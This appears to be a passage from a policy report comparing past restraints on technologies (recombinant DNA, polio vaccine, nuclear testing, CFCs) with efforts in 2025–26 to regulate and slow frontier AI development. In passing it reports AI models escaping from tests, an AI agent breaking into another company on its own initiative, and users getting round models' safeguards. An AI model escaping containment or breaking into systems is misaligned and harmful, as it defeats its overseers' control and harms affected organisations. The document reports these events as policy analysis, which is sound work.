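In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. A microbiologist who heard about the plan telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment. But methods for making recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, kept improving. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this potential risk.

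Many scientists protested the pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause ended in February 1975, when 155 people, including 21 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, should wait. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) counts four or five votes against the final statement, two of them from scientists who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

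The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, adopted the 1975 Asilomar statement as interim rules almost immediately and issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The NIH could enforce its rules without a law by withholding grants from laboratories that broke them. It did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. No government has similar control over AI companies' funding, which comes from investors and customers.

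Restraint in recombinant DNA research weakened as the rewards grew. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes the breach as inadvertent at first and the carrier as safer than the permitted ones. The laboratory destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, however, sees little evidence of effective regulation in these commercial races. Cook-Deegan also thinks that scientists would have broken the rules more often had they been more burdensome or less flexible. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work on later controversies, partly because so many involved economic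 self-interest.

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, but local governments could pass rules that did. In the summer of 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, used its public health powers to ban all recombinant DNA work for three months. A board that included clerical workers and physicians then recommended rules stricter than the federal ones. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that biotechnology companies came to prefer places with such rules, because the rules made it less likely that a frightened public would shut a laboratory down. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had adopted their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The nearby universities probably attracted many of those companies, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

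Nobody knows how much harm the pause prevented, if any. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The case therefore shows that researchers can stop when they are worried, but it offers little evidence about whether such a pause would have contained a real danger.

### The polio vaccine, 1955

The US government began licensing Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on April 12, 1955, the day results came out from a trial involving about 1.8 million children. Several companies hurried to supply a public terrified of the disease. By April 25, doctors were reporting polio in recently vaccinated children. Investigators traced most of the defective doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, and some of its batches contained live virus. Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27, and on May 7 the Surgeon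 General recommended suspending all polio vaccinations.

DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* puts the toll at about 164 people paralyzed and 10 dead. Vaccinations resumed within weeks under stricter quality control, and by August a new federal division had published revised regulations for vaccines and similar products.

Officials could act this quickly because the victims fell ill within days, the doses came from an identifiable company, and manufacturers knew what a safe vaccine required. Frontier AI doesn't meet the last condition. A regulator could stop a dangerous model just as fast, but nobody could tell the developer how to make a safe one in a few weeks.

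Cutter also had a government license. Federal licensing of such products began in 1902, after contaminated medicines killed more than two dozen children. Coleman (2017) explains that manufacturers had wanted the law, partly to eliminate substandard competitors and partly to discourage state and local governments from making the products themselves. Their motives were selfish, but the law still met a real need. In 1955, however, a license did not guarantee that each batch was safe. A license to train AI models could fail in the same way if the agency approved a developer's plans but didn't check the work.

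Whether competition caused the accident is less clear. Rival manufacturers may have felt pressure to deliver first, but a single manufacturer would also have faced pressure from frightened parents. A court later held Cutter liable even though the company had not been negligent. PharmTech argues that this ruling did more harm than good because later juries punished drug and device makers for injuries their products had not caused.

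### Nuclear weapons, 1946–63

On June 14, 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for international control to a United Nations commission. The plan drew on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who proposed an international authority that would carry out the most dangerous nuclear work itself. They argued that an authority that only policed others would not know enough to recognize new threats. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto.

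The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Whether Washington expected the plan to pass is still in dispute, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952 and France in 1960.

By the early 1960s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from a distance. Underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow,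 so the treaty allowed them to continue. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the nuclear arms race. A rule that covered only the release of frontier models could similarly protect the public from unsafe products while the race continued inside the companies.

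### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 1987

In the early 1970s, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had a quarter of the world market. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling, but a year later a DuPont spokesman still saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation," according to Environmental History's *This Day in History*.

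The Montreal Protocol, concluded on September 16, 1987, required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that did not join. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. By 2010 the world had eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

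DuPont had good commercial reasons to switch from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them. Dialogue Earth reports that it had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, that DuPont could expect a better market under a treaty, and that the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation added to the pressure.

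Even so, a company with a good substitute may need a rule before it can switch. Suppose a producer earns $10 million a year from CFCs. It would earn $12 million from the substitute if every producer had to switch, but only $3 million if it switched alone, because customers would buy cheaper CFCs elsewhere. It will keep making CFCs until a rule binds its competitors too, and will then earn $2 million more a year. CFC regulation is the clearest of the four cases in which outside intervention solved a collective-action problem.

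The Montreal Protocol built on domestic law. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) argues that the Reagan administration used the protocol to impose on the world a level of protection that Americans already had. This sequence supports the case for regulating AI at home first and seeking an international agreement afterward.

### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

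| | Recombinant DNA | Polio vaccine | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Many university laboratories | Six approved companies | One state in 1946, four in 1963 | A few large producers | A handful of American companies, dozens of Chinese ones |
| Prize | Scientific credit soon, drugs years later | Large sales at once | Military power at once | An existing market with shrinking profits | Possibly a decisive lead within a few years |
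| Visibility of violations | Low until publication | High once patients fall ill | High for atmospheric tests, low for secret work | Fairly high, since production needs large plants | High for large data centers, low for what they are doing |
| Military value | Uncertain | Low | Very high | Low | High |
| Substitutes | Safer bacteria | The same vaccine, made more carefully | None for the bomb, but underground tests for atmospheric ones | New refrigerants | Weaker models for many uses, none for a decisive lead |
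| Visible harm first? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, measured ozone loss | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| Result | Seven-month pause, then guidelines | Pause of weeks, then stricter control | No international control, later a partial test ban | Near-total phase-out | Undecided |

These cases don't support the common claim that governments will act on AI only after a disaster. The biologists paused before anyone was hurt, and the Baruch Plan failed even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Having few developers wasn't enough either, since nuclear control failed when only one country had the bomb. Nuclear weapons differed more clearly from the three successes in their military value and lack of a substitute.

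Some of the conditions that helped earlier efforts succeed also hold for frontier AI. Few companies lead the field, as with vaccines and CFCs, and some of them support binding rules. Many of the people doing the work are worried about it, as the biologists were, and break-ins have served as public warnings. Within one country, a regulator could in principle deal with AI companies much as American officials dealt with vaccine makers.

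Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI has military value, involves secrecy and offers a prize with no substitute. China also has as little reason to accept permanent second place as the Soviet Union had in 1946. The comparison is therefore more encouraging about domestic rules than about a treaty. But AI's military value could weaken domestic rules too. The Pentagon already uses frontier AI, whereas Cutter's polio vaccine had no value as a weapon in 1955.

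Four cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most. The Baruch Plan could have failed because nuclear weapons had high military value or because they had no substitute. The test ban suggests that substitutes and visibility both help, since countries gave up militarily useful tests that others could detect and tested underground instead. But that is only one treaty, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis may have mattered more.

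These cases also cannot show how often restraint succeeds. People remember them for their dramatic outcomes, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Response times varied greatly. In 1955, American officials suspended vaccinations 12 days after the first reports of illness, but the ozone treaty came about 14 years after the first scientific warning and the test ban 17 years after Baruch's speech. If the AI race lasts only three years, a government would have to act at a speed closer to that of the vaccine suspension.

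### Do societies often decline valuable technologies?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is ordinary and gives about ten examples of valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. Countries have no explicit agreement against altering human embryos, but they avoid it even though Grace thinks it could make them more competitive. The Chinese government imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

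Grace also thinks people overestimate economic incentives. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This example is less relevant to AI than it first appears, because few people had grasped what penicillin was worth, while investors already value single AI companies at over a trillion dollars.

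The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which systematically collects cases where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This definition fits the AI debate well, since much of the argument for intervention concerns harm to outsiders.

A list of resisted technologies doesn't show how often people resist. Twenty cases would be half of all tempting technologies if there were 40 of them, and 1% if there were 2,000. The list may also be missing cases of restraint, because projects that people abandon early leave few records. A few clear exceptions are still enough to refute the claim that useful technologies always arrive, though they don't show that restraint is likely in a particular case. Cosmos Institute quotes and rejects one version of that claim, that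 AI agents able to replace human workers are inevitable because they would be so useful.

Critics can also object that none of these technologies was worth as much as AI. They may be wrong about total value, since AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. However, those benefits would be spread across the world and arrive decades from now. A company deciding whether to race cares about how much it can gain for itself and how soon, so geoengineering offers it only a weak incentive.

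Grace also answers that AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so developers who believed their AI was that dangerous would have no reason to build it. That may be true when catastrophe is nearly certain. In the dilemma zone, though, companies take the risk knowingly, because a good chance of an enormous reward outweighs their own share of the danger.

Weapons are a closer comparison. Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but says they may not be very useful. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. The treaty had no inspection system to detect the program.

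Some of the successful restraints on Grace's list were probably also mistakes. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths for just ten years, the ban led to about half a million deaths.

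## Why regulators have found it hard to slow AI development

No government has limited how fast a company may develop frontier AI internally. US state and European laws mostly require companies to test their models, publish their safety plans and report accidents, while the US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A few measures can delay or stop a release. Two state legislatures passed bills that could have restricted what companies did with a dangerous model before releasing it, but one governor vetoed the first bill and another had the second weakened.

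| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Does it limit speed inside companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, audits, no use of models that are too dangerous | It might have |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No |
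| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | No, but the EU can restrict sales |
| White House vetting plan | Voluntary | Government access before release | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits | No |

### What the state and European laws do

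SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have barred a company from releasing such a model, or using it for much besides testing and further training, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. This would have kept a dangerous model out of AI research, where it could speed up work on its successors. However, the company would have made the first judgment about the risk, and the state attorney general could generally have sued only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

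California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones turned out to be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53. Among other things, it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law lets officials learn something about unreleased models but gives them no power to stop companies from developing them.

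New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. In August, Anthropic was on course to take in $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

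Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company with lenient rules could pass.

These laws use size to decide who must comply, but they don't limit it. SB 53, for example, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold in 29 days. The developer would then have to follow the disclosure rules, but it could keep training the model for as long as it liked.

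Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers apply only if the company puts the model on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before that point, so a company could use a new model to build its successor without selling either in Europe.

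The main delay to the EU's AI Act makes little direct difference to how fast companies develop frontier models, though people sometimes cite the postponement as evidence that the EU is retreating from slowing AI. It moves the rules on how businesses use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Voluntary reviews and a "morally binding" accord

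Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On June 2, Trump signed an order under which companies can let officials examine a powerful new model as early as 30 days before its release. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls this an about-face for an administration that had preferred to leave AI development alone. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as a request for previews, which companies can decline.

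Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some test questions should stay secret because companies could train their models to pass, but that doesn't explain withholding the start date.

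Even if every company takes part, the reviews may not slow development. During the 30-day review, a company can run its own final checks and use the new model for research. The plan also exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This protects small developers and their customers, but lower-cost models can still be risky.

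The government has shown that it can act more forcefully. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone for more than two weeks to comply with the Commerce Department's June order on foreign access. The order followed reports that users had found a way around the models' safeguards. It was binding and cost Anthropic sales, so it counts as external intervention in Anthropic's deployment of its models, but it didn't stop the company from developing new ones.

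On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and try to ensure that the models don't hack other systems.
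2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord covers training as well as release, so on paper it applies to more of what companies do than the EU's rules. But it sets no limit on capability or speed, and it creates no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. If an auditor concluded that a company was moving too fast, the company's board would decide whether to slow down, and its members answer to shareholders who want the company to beat its competitors.

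The accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, but the signatories and the White House seem to disagree about how soon that should happen. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the signing to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

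### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has considered stronger measures but passed none. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch," Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill on September 16 (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

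These defeats are weak evidence of how many senators supported the bills. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, so a single opponent can block quick passage. Otherwise, a bill needs floor time and usually 60 of 100 votes.

A more serious attempt came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).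 Even this draft, as Stan describes it, would have limited the release of models but not their development.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

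A single national standard would be simpler for companies, and it could be stricter than any state's. But Congress might override the state laws and put little in their place. A three-year override could also last too long, because one that began in early 2027 would run until 2030, the latest date by which Patel expects superintelligence.

The president may not be able to override state AI laws without Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) explains that Democrats will hold both chambers from January, which could bring a federal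 standard and tougher oversight. Trump will still be able to veto bills.

### Too early to know, then too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that regulators face with any new technology. At first they can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

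The early record fits the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations as the technology changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and said rules should rest on evidence about what the systems could do. At that time, no AI agent had broken into another company on its own initiative.

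By late 2026 that excuse was much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had escaped from tests, but the main federal response was a voluntary accord. Supporters of the dilemma would point to its second half, since a large part of the economy now depends on AI, but interrupting frontier development is still easier than replacing cars or power stations would be. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, Anthropic took its two newest models offline for longer, and both companies recovered. The dilemma therefore explains regulators' caution in 2024 better than their caution in 2026.

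### Work that officials can't see, and limits they can't agree on

Regulators can see a product launch, but they can't see a company using an unreleased model to design the next one. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* points out that companies know the most about their own systems and have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. Officials who rely on company reports will also miss whatever the company has missed. OpenAI, for example, overlooked early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

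But secrecy is partly a result of weak regulation. Bank regulators send examiners into banks, and a legislature could give inspectors similar access to AI companies. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from 2026. Illinois will have them from 2028, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers. If they are right, the first audits will begin after their findings would have been most useful.

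Lawmakers also have not agreed on which quantity to limit. The proposals described earlier would set limits on research compute, waiting times, measured capability or estimated risk, and each has loopholes. Newsom's veto shows how this can defeat a bill, because he could object to a size-based threshold without proposing a better one.

Yet legislators have repeatedly agreed on imperfect numbers. California chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, and several states apply their strictest rules to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A rough measure is good enough when crossing a threshold only means more paperwork, but if it meant stopping work worth billions of dollars, companies would have reason to sue over every flaw in the measure. The lack of a better measure is an obstacle, but it would matter less if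 legislators were more willing to impose costs on companies.

### Can companies move away from the rules?

Companies can avoid some laws by moving, which gives governments a reason not to pass them. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A similar concern at the national level is the fear of losing to China.

How much the threat of relocation explains regulators' difficulty depends on what a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, and the EU Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the company trained them. A company that moved its headquarters would still have to follow such rules unless it also gave up its customers there. A limit on training is easier to escape. If California alone capped training runs, a company could train in Texas and sell the finished model in San Francisco,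 unless the law made compliance a condition of selling in California.

A state or country with a large market could influence training elsewhere by making access to that market conditional on how models are developed. If a company earned 20% of its revenue in Europe and the EU refused to admit any model whose developer had exceeded a limit on research, the company would have to choose between accepting the limit and losing a fifth of its revenue. It would probably accept the limit in a long race, but in a short one it might leave Europe for a few years and come back as the winner. The objection that companies can move is stronger against state and European speed limits than against a federal one, because most frontier companies and their largest data centers are in the United States.

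SB 53 has not driven the AI industry out of California. Anthropic and OpenAI remain in San Francisco almost a year after it took effect. But this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a stricter law, because publishing the framework SB 53 requires burdens them very little.

### How much of the economy depends on AI growth?

A slowdown could hurt many people who have never worked for an AI company. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares. If a third of wealth is in AI-related shares, a 10% fall in their price costs Americans about 3.3% of their wealth. If the third refers to all shares, of which AI-related shares make up 40%, the loss is about 1.3%, which is still a large loss for a new law to cause.

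The scale of AI investment also makes a slowdown politically difficult. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Cutting that spending by a quarter would directly remove about 0.6% of GDP. The net effect would be smaller because companies import many of the chips, but any politician would notice it in an economy that grows by about 2% a year.

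Share prices are mixed evidence of how much a slowdown would cost. AI shares fell in September after Amodei and other executives called for one. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion after the November elections, according to Smith. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay, perhaps because a short, voluntary delay by one company worries investors less than a rule restricting the whole industry. Other news could also have moved prices each time.

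Exposure to AI shares probably makes federal officials more cautious, but it can't be the whole explanation. Europe has far fewer leading AI companies than the United States, and the EU didn't limit the speed of AI development either. It did have companies it hoped would grow, and in 2023 France and Germany pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect the young developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A government can therefore be reluctant to slow its AI industry even when that industry is very small.

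The leading companies' own plans also depend on growth. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Prospective shareholders thus had a reason to want regulation, but they would also have a strong financial interest in keeping it from being too strict.

### Lobbyists, donors and the White House

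Technology companies have spent heavily to influence AI policy. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying about AI and other subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the White House accord. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

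These sums are tiny for an AI company but enormous for a legislator. At a rate of $65 billion a year, $125 million is less than one day's revenue. The threat of a hostile campaign can discourage other sponsors even if the first target wins. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

The amount companies spend on lobbying doesn't show how much influence it has. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he might have done so anyway. A better clue is that the California and New York legislatures both passed a power to stop dangerous models despite the lobbying, and neither power survived the governor's review. At that stage, companies can concentrate their lobbying on one person. Governors also have their own reasons for caution, since voters hold them responsible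 for the state's economy and budget.

By September 2026, the positions in Washington had partly reversed. Vance complained that AI companies were asking to be regulated, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The article also noted that no executive had named a model that would arrive later as a result, which remained true until Anthropic's November delay. The companies may have wanted weaker rules than their essays implied. Still, company opposition does not easily explain the absence of any federal limit, because the president had rejected a slowdown that several chief executives supported. Governments' ambitions for national leadership can push them toward speed, as Open Magazine argues.

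Resistance from political leaders is the best explanation for the federal record and for what happened to the two state bills. It explains less about Europe, where the Commission itself proposed the AI Act. The more likely reason there is that almost nobody asked for limits on the speed of AI development. The EU wrote the Act mainly as a product-safety law. Such laws deal with whether a product is safe to sell and don't normally restrict how quickly the manufacturer develops the next one. Pacing became a mainstream proposal only in the summer of 2026, so legislators have had just a few months to respond to it.

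### Does the public want a slowdown?

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and SCSP asked 3,128 adults whether they would prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible.

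The wording probably raised support in the first answer. It combined AI safety with the security of people's data, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. It also presented slower AI development as something the rules might cause as a side effect, and it mentioned no harm to jobs, savings or medicine. The result is good evidence that people want safety rules, but weaker evidence that they want limits on the pace of AI development.

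Other polls have had similar results. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In results published in April 2025, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025 about AI that surpasses humans, and 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That question comes closest to asking about a halt, but the institute campaigns for one, so its wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's or Pew's.

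All three surveys took place before the break-ins of 2026, which Martin lists among the causes of a further shift in public opinion. Regulators have done so little despite public support, possibly because AI gets little attention. Smith says it was rarely the headline issue in the November campaign.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of voters favor safety rules and 9% oppose them, but only one voter in a hundred on each side would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who supports the rules gains 0.8 points and loses 0.09. If opponents respond with advertising on unrelated subjects that lowers the candidate's support by one point, the candidate loses votes overall, even though nearly nine times as many voters favor the rules as oppose them. The result would change if AI caused a disaster or large job losses that made more people vote on the issue.

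### How experts rank the race

AI experts also regard competition as dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part, and those with relevant expertise rated each of 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics," a race in which companies or states release unsafe AI to gain an advantage.

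Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, first if nobody adds new safeguards and then if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | No new safeguards | Pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
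| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts thought that pragmatic steps would remove 58% of the risk from competition, but only about 44% of the risk from dangerous capabilities. This supports the claim that outsiders can do something useful about a race. It doesn't show that they should limit its speed, because the survey didn't specify the steps, and one expert might have been thinking of audits while another was thinking of a treaty.

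The ranking is also less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The fifth-ranked risk, false information, had a severity of 3.44, so the top five scores are close together. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

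"Catastrophe" was also defined broadly, and included any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The technology sell-off in November was 25 times that amount. A fall in share prices isn't the same as damage done by AI, but the comparison shows that an event could meet the definition without threatening civilization. The 16.6% therefore should not be used as the probability of extinction in the economic models discussed earlier.

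For most risks, the experts rated AI developers and governments as the most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues infer from the competitive pressure on developers that voluntary action is not enough. But the same argument comes from the race models, and the survey doesn't test it independently. Han, who helped create those models, is one of the study's many authors.

### Have regulators been right to hold back?

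Some people think the record shows good judgment. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, argues that Paul was right to stop the bill, citing its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. With a badly designed kill switch, an official could shut down a model by mistake, or a hacker could do it deliberately. If hospitals and power companies relied on the model, the shutdown could do more harm than the model would have.

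Regulators also have broader reasons for restraint. In Han and colleagues' model, a safety rule lowers welfare when the risk of disaster is small, and nobody has measured the risk well enough to show that it isn't. Regulators can also learn more by waiting. A limit based on what experts knew in 2023 would probably have relied on training compute, which has since become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

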